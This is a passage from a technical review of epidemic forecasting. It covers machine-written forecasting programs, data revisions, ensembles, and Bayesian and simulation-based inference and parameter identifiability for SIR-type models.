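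Researchers can also put ideas into ERA's instructions. ERA used short public descriptions to reconstruct eight models that teams had submitted to the COVID-19 hub, and six of the reconstructions scored better than the originals. Aygün and colleagues then had it merge pairs of these models, and 11 of the 26 hybrids scored better than both of the models they combined. The best hybrids mostly joined different kinds of model, such as a model of disease spread with an autoregression, or a machine-learning model with a seasonal average.

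In this experiment, 14 strategies beat the hub's ensemble. The test covered 52 jurisdictions and four horizons but only three forecast dates, so its 624 forecasts amount to far fewer than 624 independent tests. Most of the strategies' components also came from the methods of the hub's human teams.

### An 11% lead that came from revised data

Aygün and colleagues ran a longer test on the 2024–25 COVID-19 season. For each forecasting period, ERA searched for the program with the best score over the preceding six weeks. The resulting forecasts had an average WIS of 25.9, compared with 29.1 for the hub's ensemble, an improvement of 11%.

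However, ERA used data from May 2025, while the hub's teams worked from each week's provisional counts. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) sorted the same forecasts by how much the authorities later revised the last count available to the teams.

| Later revision of the last count | Share of forecasts | ERA's average WIS divided by the ensemble's |
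|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Where revisions hardly changed the count, the two performed equally well. The nine combinations of place and week with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, account for a fifth of ERA's total lead. One forecast date just after Christmas 2024, when reporting was poor, accounts for 28% of the lead.

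Bracher and Funk conclude that nearly all of the lead came from the revised data. Sorting forecasts this way is not a controlled experiment, since places with large revisions may differ in other ways. Rerunning ERA on archived data would be a cleaner test. But it is hard to think of another reason for the lead to vanish exactly where both sides had the same information. Matching the ensemble was still a good result for machine-written programs.

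### What changed in 2025–26, and what first place can show

For the following season, Google submitted its forecasts in real time, which rules out this problem. It also changed the method to combine several programs, whereas ERA had selected one for each period (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*). The search produced models that worked in different ways for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV, and their ensemble matched or beat CDC's ensembles for all three diseases.

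Two other design choices mattered in later experiments on past data. Scoring the programs on log counts prevented "reward hacking", in which a search improves the score without improving the forecasts. Raw counts probably make this easier because a few large states dominate the average. An automated judge also checked that each program used the epidemiological theory in its instructions.

The rank is evidence of skill because Google could not have known the outcomes and CDC did the scoring. Google's earlier claims relied partly on public leaderboards run by Nicholas Reich, who co-authored the paper by Martinson and colleagues and, as Google Research (2026) discloses, is a consultant on the project. CDC's evaluation does not depend on those leaderboards.

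A single season has only one national peak, so a model can rank first partly by luck. Under the assumptions of the earlier example with 16 versions of a model, luck alone would make the best of 39 equally good models look about 11% better than average. A different model has come first every year since 2021, if 2024–25 is judged on raw counts. A rank also doesn't show the size of the lead, which can be large or a fraction of a percent.

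The results for the other two diseases make luck a less likely explanation. Influenza peaked in late December 2025, COVID-19 a week later at an unusually low level, and RSV not until late February, so Google's system had to forecast three rather different curves. However, all three came from the same winter and the same reporting system. Bracher and Funk, who had rejected the 2024–25 claim, call the new performance convincing and add that forecasters' relative performance can change markedly over time.

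It is reasonable to conclude that automatically written models can now compete with the best human teams. It is much less certain that Google will win again next season. The rank also doesn't show which part of the system accounts for its performance, because Google changed the search and began combining models at the same time.

### Mechanistic, statistical and machine-learning models

Comparisons between types of model depend on how the models are classified. In 2023–24, CDC classified them by searching the teams' descriptions for certain words. "SEIR" or "renewal" put a model in the mechanistic category, and "neural" or "Bayesian" put it under artificial intelligence and machine learning. A model whose description contained none of the search words was classified as statistical. The categories could overlap, so a Bayesian SEIR model would have counted as both mechanistic and machine learning,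 although few statisticians would call it machine learning. CDC asked the teams to check the classifications, but an average for "machine-learning models" still combines very different models.

The types of model are also merging. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lemaitre and Lessler, 2026) describes a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, trained partly on epidemics simulated by mechanistic models. The simulations give the network many more seasons to learn from than have occurred, but if they leave out something important about influenza, the network may learn the same mistake.

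Models with epidemiological structure can still compete. CEPH-Rtrend_fluH, from a family of time-since-infection models, had the smallest mean absolute error for influenza in 2024–25, 187 admissions compared with the ensemble's 197. PSI-PROF did best that season on WIS, which also takes the prediction intervals into account. Rama and colleagues found that their neural-network hybrid did better than a mechanistic model in London, but that the mechanistic model was slightly more accurate on artificial epidemics.

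### Pretrained models and language models

Pretrained time-series models, often called foundation models, learn from large collections of series on many subjects and can then forecast a disease from its recent counts without further training. *Chronos-2* (2026) tests one such model against the RespiCast ensemble, using relative WIS. The pretrained model did better at longer horizons, particularly for acute respiratory infections.

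This is impressive for a model with no epidemiological equations, because the RespiCast ensemble had beaten most of the individual models in it. A small health agency could also use such a model without employing a modelling team. A season of live submissions would be stronger evidence, though, because it would rule out revised inputs and overlap with the training data.

A wider comparison, *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026), evaluates 17 neural-network models that forecast US influenza one to four weeks ahead. It tests them on later weeks in the same regions and on new regions, which is a useful check for an agency with a short data history. But it uses only single-number forecasts and measures based on squared error, so it can't show how well any model estimates uncertainty, and the top-ranked model could still be a poor choice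 for a hub.

A language model can forecast an epidemic directly or write code that makes the forecasts. *EpiLLM* (2025) takes the first approach. It converts counts from many places and dates into tokens, the units in which language models process text, and has the model continue the sequence. It outperformed the alternatives in its developers' own experiments. Google takes the second approach, which produces ordinary code that people can read and rerun when a forecast goes wrong. The prospective results from 2025–26 support using language models to write forecasting code, but they don't settle how well the models forecast directly.

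### Why ensembles usually do well

Suppose three models miss by +30, −10 and −25 admissions in one week. The same three errors occur in each of the next two weeks, but they rotate so that each model makes each error once. Each model then has an average absolute error of 21.7 admissions, while the median of their forecasts is off by 10 every week. One model matches the median each week, but nobody knows beforehand which one it will be.

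Part of the benefit is guaranteed if a hub averages the models' quantiles, since the WIS of the combined forecast can never be worse than the average WIS of its members. This is because the quantile penalty grows in a straight line on either side of the outcome, so errors in opposite directions cancel and errors in the same direction average out. FluSight uses the median of the quantiles, which lacks this guarantee but is less affected by extreme submissions. If four models predict 90, 100, 110 and 1,000 admissions, the mean is 325 and the median is 105.

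Being better than the average member is not enough to reach the top of a leaderboard, however. For that, the models need to make different mistakes. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) studies this with a simple example and with the correlations among real COVID-19 models. If n unbiased models each have errors with standard deviation σ, and any two have correlation ρ, the error of their average has standard deviation

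σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With σ = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Correlation between errors | 10 models | 40 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

An extra 30 models add almost nothing to an ensemble when errors are highly correlated. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* therefore argues that modellers should aim for real diversity when they fit models and build ensembles. The US COVID-19 ensemble of 2024–25 ranked first even though far fewer models contributed than for influenza, so the number of models alone evidently does not determine how well an ensemble performs.

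### When one entry beats the ensemble

By the same formula, a single model whose errors are 15% smaller than the others' should beat the average of all 40 if the correlation is 0.8. FluSight's median makes it easier for a single model to win, because it gives a team that has lost to the baseline all season the same weight as the leader. The obvious alternative is to weight models by past performance, but the leaders change from year to year, so the weights would partly reflect luck.

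A model can also outperform the ensemble because it uses data that most of the others don't. UMass-flusion, the only model to do better than the ensemble in 2023–24, was trained on several sources of influenza data as well as the short record of hospital admissions. If only a few teams use an extra source, it has little effect on the ensemble's median forecast.

Some of these "single" winners are themselves ensembles. UMass-flusion combines several component models, and Google's entry combines many programs. Their success suggests that a team that chooses the members of its ensemble deliberately can do better than a hub that accepts nearly everyone who submits, but it is weak evidence against combining forecasts. The hub has the advantage of not depending on one team's judgement or continued participation.

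### Horizon and size of place

Forecasts become less accurate at longer horizons, but at different rates. In Delphi's 2024–25 tests, seasonal forecasts, based only on the same weeks of earlier years, were poor at every horizon and deteriorated little. Models that used recent counts were much better for the next week but lost more of their accuracy at longer horizons. Of these, autoregressive models generally deteriorated less than the others.

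This suggests relying on recent data for the near future and on past seasons further ahead. Delphi built a mixture of the two in which, for the outermost quantiles, the weight on past seasons rose from 5% at the shortest horizon to 90% at the longest. The mixture was competitive while influenza was rising but fell behind at the peak and afterwards, probably because the season was higher and longer than the past seasons it relied on.

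Models also tend to beat the baseline by more in large places. In 2023–24, CDC found generally lower relative WIS in populous states such as Texas and California than in Alaska or Puerto Rico. Random variation explains much of this difference, because it is larger relative to the counts in small places. For example, if expected admissions rise from 800 to 1,000 in a large state, with Poisson variation around both, a forecast of exactly the expected number has a root mean squared error of 32. That is about 85% lower than the error of 204 from repeating last week's count. If expected admissions rise from 8 to 10 in a small state, the two errors are 3.2 and 4.7, a reduction of only about a third.

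Data quality probably contributes too. Bracher and Funk saw signs of heavy revisions in Puerto Rico and Washington, DC, and a model that starts from a wrong count will forecast badly whatever the population size. An agency in a small state cannot count on the accuracy reported on a national leaderboard.

### Turning points

Ensembles have repeatedly forecast poorly during rapid change. In 2023–24 the FluSight ensemble's 50% intervals missed the rise in November and the fall in January. Two years later even the 95% intervals missed both. Averaging can't remove an error that the member models share, and they share much of their error near a turning point because most of them use the same recent counts and project something like the recent trend.

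Delphi divided the 2024–25 season into a rise, a peak and a decline. The peak phase ran from the first week to the last week with at least half of the maximum count. Nearly all models had a WIS about twice as high in this phase as in the other two. Some of that difference arises because WIS tends to increase with the size of the counts, which are largest in the peak phase. In the sample forecasts, Delphi's models and the better models from other teams predicted the downturn far too early, which is clearer evidence of a fault.

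One model simply extended the last four weeks in a straight line. During the peak and the decline, its forecasts were right most of the time but occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. Evaluators would therefore have rated it well on a typical week but ranked it near the bottom on its average performance over the season.

Part of the forecast error comes from the data. Delphi also ran one of its models with the revised counts, which no forecaster had at the time. The score improved by about 20%, mainly during the rise and the peak. Faster and more complete reporting could therefore improve forecasts when they matter most, without any change to the models. The rest of the error would remain, since forecasters cannot learn from even accurate counts how people will behave over the holidays.

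Correcting forecasts for a model's past errors is risky because the errors do not always go in the same direction. In the winter of 2024–25, American and German models both predicted that admissions would start falling earlier than they did. In January 2026, American admissions fell below the ensemble's intervals. A team that had responded to the first winter's errors by predicting later downturns would have made its forecasts worse in the second.

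## Fitting a model when infections are not observed

A modeller can score a forecast of a week's hospital admissions once the week is over. An explanation of the same epidemic is harder to judge because it depends on quantities such as the transmission rate and on infections that nobody recorded. To estimate these quantities, the modeller has to calculate how probable the reports are, accounting for the many ways the infections behind them could have happened.

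### The likelihood of a hidden epidemic

If every infection and removal time is known, the likelihood of the SIR model is easy to calculate. For n cases in a population of N people, Auranen, Halloran and Minin (2017), in *Data augmentation in the general epidemic model*, write it, apart from a constant, as

L(β, γ) = ∏ βI(i)S(i) × ∏ γI(r) × exp(−∫ [βI(t)S(t)/N + γI(t)] dt).

The first product runs over the infection times i after the first case, and the second over the removal times r. The exponential is the probability that no other events happened between these times. The best estimate of γ is n divided by the total time people spent infectious. If 30 people were infectious for a total of 390 days, γ is 30/390 = 0.077 per day, or an average infectious period of 13 days.

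Surveillance data rarely include infection times. Write x for the complete history of the epidemic, y for the reports and θ for the parameters. The likelihood of the reports is then

π(y | θ) = ∫ π(x | θ) π(y | x, θ) dx.

The first factor is the probability of a history under the transmission model. The second, the observation model, is the probability of the reports given that history. The integral sums the product of the two over every history that could have produced the reports.

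For a household of two, the likelihood can be calculated by hand. Ann is infectious from day 1, and each day she has a 30% chance of infecting Ben. An infectious person recovers at the end of each day with probability 25%, and Ben becomes infectious the day after he is infected. Ann recovers at the end of day 3 and Ben at the end of day 5, so Ben was infected on day 1, 2 or 3. These three possible histories have probabilities of 0.0044, 0.0042 and 0.0039, and the likelihood of the two recovery dates is their sum, 0.0125.

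The sum soon becomes impossible to calculate this way. A much-studied smallpox outbreak in Abakaliki, Nigeria, had 30 cases among 120 people. The removal times were recorded, but 29 of the infection times are unknown. If each of those infections could have happened on any of only ten days, there would be 10²⁹ histories to add up.

Mathematicians have found ways to calculate the likelihood for some models. Suchard and coauthors (2016) developed an algorithm that directly computes the likelihood of counts observed at intervals, a calculation researchers had considered intractable since the SIR model first appeared. *Fast likelihood calculations for emerging epidemics* (Ball and Neal, 2025) calculates the exact likelihood of the smallpox removal times. The calculation took about 45 minutes for 10,000 combinations of β and γ, and the matrices involved grow with the population. For larger or more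 complicated epidemics, modellers usually avoid calculating the integral exactly.

### Filling in the missing infections

Data augmentation treats the unknown infection times as extra parameters. O'Neil and Roberts (1999), in *Bayesian inference for partially observed stochastic epidemics*, combined it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a way of sampling from a posterior distribution by making many small random changes. The inputs are the removal times, priors for β and γ, and a formula for the complete-data likelihood. In the version that Auranen and colleagues teach, the computer starts from a guess at the infection times and then repeats two steps:

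1. It draws new values of β and γ, given the current infection times. With gamma priors, both follow gamma distributions, which are easy to sample.
2. It proposes a new time for one of the infections. If the new history has a higher likelihood, the computer accepts it. If the likelihood is only a third as high, it accepts with probability one third.

After many thousands of rounds, the algorithm has produced a sample of parameter values and infection histories from their joint posterior. Ignoring the histories leaves a sample from the posterior for β and γ, without calculating the integral. In an ongoing outbreak the number of infections is also unknown, so the algorithm has to add and delete infections, which requires a more complicated method called reversible-jump MCMC.

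The main weakness is that the estimates move slowly. If the current infection times are early, the infectious periods are long, so the computer draws a low γ, which makes early infection times more plausible. In a large outbreak, a day of computing may barely change the estimates if the computer updates one infection at a time.

Data augmentation can also miss a whole region of parameter values that fit the data well. Two weeks after the last smallpox removal, nobody could be sure from the removal times alone that the outbreak had ended. Ball and Neal found that the likelihood at that point has two peaks. One has an R0 of 1.17 and an average infectious period of 13 days. The other is 2.7 times as high, with an R0 of 42.6 and an average infectious period of about 260 days, and implies that the whole village had caught smallpox long before. The second peak gives the maximum-likelihood estimate,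 though few epidemiologists would believe it. A data-augmentation run that starts near the first peak is extremely unlikely to reach the second, which may be why earlier analyses had not reported it.

Newer algorithms update the unobserved infection history more efficiently. Neill, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested one of these, the Rippler algorithm, on simulated data and on the spread of drug-resistant *E. coli* in Malawi in *Non-centering for discrete-valued state transition models*. They report a good balance between how quickly it explores possible histories and how much computation it needs.

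Parameter intervals can be unreliable when the missing infection times are filled in just once, for example by spreading each week's infections evenly over the week, and then treated as data. *Marginal Likelihood Inference for Fitting Dynamical Survival Analysis Models* (2026) tests this kind of shortcut and finds that the intervals contain the true values less and less often as the population grows. This is probably because a larger population narrows the intervals but does not remove the error in the filled-in times.

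### Particle filters

A particle filter runs many simulated epidemics, called particles, alongside the data. It needs a model that can simulate the epidemic from one report to the next and an observation model that gives the probability of each report. Suppose three particles have 40, 60 and 100 new infections this week, each infection has a 20% chance of being reported, and the health authority reports 15 cases.

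| Infections in the particle | Probability of 15 reports | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.005 | 4% |
| 60 | 0.076 | 59% |
| 100 | 0.048 | 37% |

The average of the three probabilities, 0.043, estimates how probable this week's report was, given the earlier ones. The filter then draws three particles with replacement, using the weights, and runs them forward another week. The product of the weekly averages estimates the likelihood for the whole epidemic. A real filter uses thousands of particles. A modeller can search for the parameters with the highest estimated likelihood, or use the estimate inside MCMC to sample from the posterior.

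The filter fails when almost no particle fits the data. If the authority had reported 60 cases, the particle with 100 infections would have received nearly all the weight, and the next week would have started with three copies of it. If the particles also have different values of β, repeated selection eliminates most of those values, as *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) warns.

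Sudden changes in an epidemic make this worse. *Stochastic network epidemic model and particle filter* (2026) applies a filter to influenza in Japan and, when too few particles come close to the latest count, replaces every particle with two others, one with a slightly higher parameter value and one with a slightly lower value. This helps the filter follow the epidemic, but it also lets the parameter drift, so the result no longer estimates a single fixed transmission rate.

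### Approximate Bayesian computation

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) fits a model by simulation, without a likelihood formula. The computer repeatedly draws parameter values from the prior, simulates an epidemic with them, and keeps the values if the distance between the simulated and real data, by a chosen measure, is within a set tolerance. The values kept are a sample from an approximate posterior.

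*Discrete-time compartmental models with partially observed data* (Viscardi, Lachi and Baccini, 2025) compared ABC with data augmentation on a simulated 90-day SIR epidemic in 10,000 people. The true infectious period was 14 days and the true R0 was 3. In this test, daily infections were known and recoveries were hidden. The table shows the most probable values with 90% intervals.

| Data and method | Infectious period, days | R0 |
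|---|---|---|
| Infections and recoveries | 13.96 (13.75–14.25) | 3.01 (2.93–3.08) |
| Infections only, data augmentation | 14.08 (13.18–15.09) | 3.00 (2.90–3.12) |
| Infections only, ABC | 13.97 (12.93–15.15) | 3.02 (2.88–3.14) |

Hiding the recoveries made the interval for the infectious period about four times as wide, while the choice of method mattered much less. Data augmentation took 11 minutes and ABC took 9. ABC also worked with weekly totals. Viscardi and colleagues considered data augmentation infeasible for those totals because it would have had to fill in too many missing values. This was a fairly easy test, since the model was correct and had only two unknown parameters.

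ABC needs many simulations when few of them closely match the data. Viscardi and colleagues used uniform priors, from 0 to 6 for R0 and from 7 to 21 days for the infectious period. Only about one draw in 200 from these priors is within 0.1 of the true R0 and within a day of the true period, and each further unknown parameter makes a good draw rarer. Even with the right parameters, a simulated epidemic may look quite different from the observed one by chance. Viscardi and colleagues therefore tightened the tolerance in stages, drawing new values near those that had produced close matches in the previous stage.

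A looser tolerance saves time but makes the posterior less accurate. Alternatively, ABC can compare only a few summaries of the data, such as the total number of cases. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Stochastic Epidemic Models Using Final Outcome Data* (2026) points out that ABC can sometimes be exact when the final size of a simple SIR epidemic is the only observation. With a weekly series, the final size discards information about timing, and it is often unclear which summaries would preserve it.

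Neural networks can learn useful summaries from simulated epidemics and then produce a posterior directly. *Assessment of Simulation-based Inference Methods for Stochastic Compartmental Models in Epidemiological Research* (Wieland, Waßmuth and colleagues, 2025) compared such a network with MCMC based on a particle filter. Both methods gave reliable estimates for simple simulated epidemics. In a COVID-19 model with two variants, both fitted the data well but produced differently shaped posteriors, because many combinations of parameters gave almost the same epidemic. The comparison leaves out some of the particle filter's hardest cases, because the researchers discarded some simulated data sets that would have made the filter unstable.

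### How infections become reports

All three methods can give wrong answers if the observation model is wrong. The simplest choice is binomial reporting, in which each infection appears in the data independently with probability ρ. For H infections, the expected number of reports is ρH and the variance is ρ(1 − ρ)H. With 1,000 infections a week and a 20% reporting probability, about 95% of weekly counts should lie between 175 and 225.

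Real reporting is rarely this regular. A laboratory closes for a holiday, or a news story prompts thousands of people to get tested, and many reports change together. To allow for this, modellers often use the negative binomial distribution, which has the same mean but a variance of

ρH + kρ²H²,

where k measures the extra variation. With k = 0.2, the standard deviation in the example is 91 reports instead of 13, and the 95% range is roughly 65 to 410.

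A report of 300 cases in that week would be an ordinary fluctuation under the negative binomial model but practically impossible under the binomial one. A modeller who assumes binomial reporting may therefore mistake more testing for more infections, as with the changing test rules in Toronto. Their intervals for the parameters may also be about a seventh of the correct width, because the counts are much less precise than the modeller assumes. But a large k can hide a bad transmission model, because the model's errors then look like noise in the reports.

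The assumed value of ρ, the probability of observing a case, also affects the estimate of R0. *Gaussian approximations for fast Bayesian inference of partially observed branching processes* (2025) refits a model to a simulated outbreak with different values of ρ. Lower values lead to higher estimates of R0, because only a larger epidemic could have produced the same number of observed cases.

### Why cumulative counts give false precision

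During the West African Ebola epidemic, many modellers fitted a deterministic curve to the running total of cases, which makes the errors dependent. Suppose a model predicts 20 reports a week for five weeks, and the authority reports 20, 35, 20, 20 and 20. The weekly data contain one error, of 15 reports. The running total is 15 too high from week 2 onwards, so a method that assumes independent errors counts the same error four times. The running total is also smoother than the weekly counts, so the data seem less noisy than they are.

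King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2014), in *Avoidable errors in the modeling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, measured the resulting errors by simulating 1,500 epidemics with a stochastic SEIR model, 500 at each of three levels of reporting noise (k = 0, 0.2 and 0.5). Each epidemic lasted 39 weeks in a population the size of Guinea's, with an R0 of 1.4 and a reporting probability of 20%. They then fitted the deterministic version of the model to the weekly counts and to the running totals.

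The estimates of R0 were about right on average with either kind of data. But with running totals, the 99% confidence intervals contained the true R0 only about 25% of the time. The estimates of k were also far too low, which made the fits look excellent.

King and colleagues found the same pattern in the real Ebola data up to 1 October 2014. The table compares 95% intervals for R0 from a stochastic model fitted to weekly counts and a deterministic model fitted to running totals.

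| Country | R0, weekly counts | k | R0, running totals | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 1.2 (1.1–1.3) | 0.37 | 1.2 (1.2–1.24) | 0.024 |
| Liberia | 1.9 (1.7–2.2) | 0.24 | 2.0 (1.9–2.1) | 0.02 |
| Sierra Leone | 1.3 (1.2–1.4) | 0.038 | 1.3 (1.25–1.31) | 0.0011 |

The true values are unknown here, but the simulations make the narrower intervals hard to trust. They are narrow mainly because the model was fitted to running totals, since a deterministic model fitted to weekly counts gave intervals almost as wide as the stochastic model's. The deterministic assumption does more harm in forecasts, where uncertainty grows too slowly with the horizon because the model leaves out chance variation.

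Some modellers used running totals for practical reasons. *Changing Burial Practices Explain Temporal Trends in the 2014 Ebola Outbreak* (2017) explains that these were the only figures available until fairly late in the outbreak. Reporting errors sometimes made the totals fall, so some weekly counts calculated from them would have been negative. These problems may justify a rough estimate of R0 from running totals, but they don't make the usual confidence intervals valid.

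### When only removals are seen

Even with the right model and an exact calculation, hidden infections can make the answer depend heavily on the prior. Gibson and colleagues describe an example that Gibson and Renshaw had worked out in 2001. Infections arrive at a constant rate a, starting from nobody infected, and each infected person is removed at rate m. After time t, the expected number of infected people is (a/m)(1 − e^(−mt)). Removals therefore occur at rate

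a(1 − e^(−mt)).

When m is very small, this is approximately a × m × t, so the removal times provide information only about the product of a and m. For example, 10 infections a day with an average infectious period of 100 days imply about five removals in the first ten days, as do 1,000 infections a day with an average infectious period of 10,000 days. The likelihood stays almost constant as a rises and m falls in proportion, however large a becomes.

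Now give a an exponential prior with mean 1/g, which becomes vaguer as g approaches zero. Averaging the likelihood of n removal times t₁, …, tₙ over this prior gives

π(m | data) ∝ π(m) × ∏ (1 − e^(−mtᵢ)) / (A(m) + g)^(n+1),

where A(m) = tₙ − (1 − e^(−mtₙ))/m. Suppose the prior density of m is flat near zero. With g = 0, the expression then behaves like 1/m for small m. The range from 0.001 to 0.01 gets about as much weight as the range from 0.0001 to 0.001, and so on without end. The total is infinite, and as g approaches zero, all the posterior probability moves towards m = 0.

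Suppose health workers see five removals, on days 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and m has a uniform prior between 0 and 1 per day. Before the data, the probability that the average infectious period exceeds 100 days is 1%. Afterwards it depends on the prior for a:

| Prior mean of a, infections per day | Posterior probability of a period over 100 days |
|---|---|
| 100 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 28% |
| 1 million | 52% |
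| 1 trillion | 71% |

A modeller might choose a prior mean of a million to avoid influencing the result, but would then conclude that the infectious period probably exceeds three months, even though the five removal times provide no evidence for this.

The problem disappears if infections are also observed. The likelihood then splits into one part containing only a and another containing only m, so the prior for a has no effect on the estimate of m. If the five people were infectious for 15 days in total and nobody else caught the disease, the best estimate of m is 5/15 per day, or an infectious period of three days. The probability of a period over 100 days is then less than one in ten million.

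Priors based on real knowledge can help when data are indirect. In *Comparing Bayesian and frequentist inference in biological models*, Mohammed, Karami and Chowell (2025) found that Bayesian fits did better than least squares for a model of Spain's first COVID-19 wave that included unreported infections. Least squares did well when the data covered everything in the model.

Fitting a model to the smallpox outbreak also requires an informative prior. As the transmission rate goes to infinity, the likelihood two weeks after the last removal levels off at about 6% of its maximum, so a flat prior on that rate would not give a valid posterior. With the informative priors from earlier studies, Ball and Neal obtained a posterior mean of 1.20 for R0, compared with the maximum-likelihood estimate of 42.6.

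## What partial data cannot determine

Two very different epidemics can produce the same reports, most easily at the start of an outbreak, while almost everyone is still susceptible. A better algorithm for fitting the model can't determine from those reports which epidemic occurred.

### Two outbreaks with the same reports

Early in an SIR epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − γ. If I₀ people are infectious on day 0 and the reporting fraction is ρ, the expected number of reports per day is

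ρ × β × I₀ × exp((β − γ)t).

Compare two outbreaks:

| | Outbreak A | Outbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β, per day | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Removal rate γ, per day | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reporting fraction ρ | 10% | 25% |
| Infectious people on day 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Reports per day on day 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Growth rate per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| R0 | 1.67 | 2.0 |

Both curves start at 5 reports a day and reach 20 on day 7 and 82 on day 14. The reports can determine only two numbers, the starting level and the growth rate, but the model has four unknowns. If clinical studies show that people are infectious for five days, a modeller can fix γ at 0.2, and R0 must then be 2. The reporting fraction is still unknown, because a lower fraction with a larger I₀ would give the same curve.

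The curves separate once many people have caught the infection. In a city of one million with no prior immunity, outbreak A would eventually infect about 68% of people and produce 68,000 reports. Outbreak B would infect about 80% and produce 199,000.

### Structural and practical identifiability

A parameter is structurally identifiable if continuous, noise-free data would determine it uniquely. It is practically identifiable if the available data are enough to estimate it with useful precision. Dankwa, Brouwer and Donnelly (2022) explain in *Structural identifiability of compartmental models for infectious disease transmission* that structural identifiability is necessary for practical identifiability but does not guarantee it. Both depend on the type of data as well as the model.

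Differential algebra tests the structural property. The idea is to eliminate everything unobserved from the equations and see which parameters remain. Suppose y = ρI, so the authority knows of a fraction ρ of the people who are currently infectious. The SIR equation for I gives y′/y = βS/N − γ. Differentiating once more and substituting for S leaves

(y′/y)′ = −[β/(ρN)] × (y′ + γy).

This equation contains only y, γ and the combination β/(ρN). Perfect data therefore determine γ and the effective reproduction number, which equals 1 + (y′/y)/γ. They cannot determine β and ρ separately, because doubling both leaves the curve unchanged. Software can do the elimination for larger models, as Liyanage, Saucedo and colleagues (2025) show in *A Tutorial on Structural Identifiability of Epidemic Models Using StructuralIdentifiability.jl*.

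Sometimes a few separate solutions remain instead of a whole range. Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen (2026), in *Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model*, show that swapping the rate of becoming infectious and the removal rate can leave the number of infectious people unchanged at every moment, if the starting numbers also change. They simulated an epidemic with rates of 0.3 and 0.1 and ran a fitting algorithm from a million different initial guesses, about 80% of which led to the swapped values. In this example, the swapped solution requires the number of people susceptible at the start to be 2.1 times the whole population, so a modeller who knows the population size can discard it.

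A likelihood profile tests practical identifiability. The modeller fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time, and records the log-likelihood of the best fit. The values whose log-likelihood lies within 1.92 of the maximum form an approximate 95% confidence interval. A flat profile means the other parameters can compensate for almost any value of the fixed one.

Another test is to simulate data with known parameters and try to recover them. Saucedo, Laubmeier and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Practical Identifiability Methods for an SEIR Model*, generated 10,000 noisy data sets at each of several noise levels, up to 30%, and fitted the model to each one. They called a parameter identifiable if its average relative error was no larger than the noise level. New infections gave the best results and cumulative counts the worst, and frequent sampling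 and data from around the peak both helped. The test was fairly lenient, because an average error of 29% would pass at the highest noise level and every search started from the true values, so it could easily miss a problem like the swapped rates.

### When the whole epidemic is available

With perfect data on new reports from an entire SIR epidemic, the answer depends on what the modeller knows about the population.

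| Known in advance | What the reports determine |
|---|---|
| Population size and number initially susceptible | β, γ, R0 and the reporting fraction |
| Population size only | γ, the effective reproduction number and β/ρ |
| That everyone was susceptible, but not the population size | β, γ, R0 and ρ × N |
| Neither | γ, the effective reproduction number and β/(ρN) |

We can recover the reporting fraction in the first case because the shape of the curve determines R0, and R0 determines the share of people who catch the infection. If R0 was 2 and everyone in a city of one million was susceptible at the start, about 800,000 people were infected. If the city counted 80,000 reports, the reporting fraction was 10%.

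Pant, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving parameter uncertainty in SIR models through population-level serological surveillance*, make a stronger claim, that case data alone leave infinitely many scenarios equally plausible. Their proof assumes that the population size is known but the starting numbers are not. Under that assumption it is correct, as a variation on their main example shows:

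| | Nobody immune at the start | Half already immune |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Reporting fraction | 10% | 20% |
| R0 | 2 | 4 |
| Infections | About 800,000 | About 400,000 |
| Reports | About 80,000 | About 80,000 |

Halving the numbers of susceptible and infectious people while doubling β halves the number of infections each day. Doubling the reporting fraction then keeps the number of reported cases the same. Pant and colleagues allowed β to go up to 1, so R0 could be anything from 2 to 10 in this example.

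But all these alternatives require some people to be immune already, because the true scenario had none. If the pathogen is new, a modeller with perfect data can rule them all out. The claim is therefore too broad for a new virus, though reasonable for influenza or a later wave of COVID-19. Even with a new virus, the population at risk may be smaller than the census figure, for example if the infection never reaches some districts. The reports then determine only the product ρ × N.

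Pant and colleagues also warn of errors above 1,000% when modellers treat reported infections as all infections. With one infection in 50 detected, their fitted curve was within 2% of the data, but γ was about eleven times too high, β about six times too high and R0 about half its true value. The growth rate, β − γ, was still about right. The fitted model produced a small epidemic in a large population because its infectious period was less than a day instead of ten days. A modeller who fixed the infectious period at ten days could not have fitted the data so well and would probably have noticed the problem, so these errors are closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

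Shayak, Jahedi and Yorke (2026), in *Ambiguity in identifying parameters of an SIR model*, start from the more favourable assumption that everyone is susceptible. They prove that the growth rate at the start and the rate of decline at the end together determine R0 and the infectious period. They then argue that real data cannot do this, and fit the SIR model to New York City's Omicron wave in two ways:

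| | Short infectious period | Long infectious period |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious period, days | 2.9 | 25.6 |
| R0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Share of susceptible people who catch Omicron | 59% | 99.6% |
| Relative error of the fit | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Days for cases to halve at the end | 5 | 18 |

The two curves are almost identical except in the tail, where the counts are so small that the difference barely affects the least-squares fit. The error stays close to 6% for every infectious period in between, so the profile is nearly flat. Shayak and colleagues instead read the growth and decline directly from a logarithmic plot and obtained an R0 of 3.5 and an infectious period of ten days.

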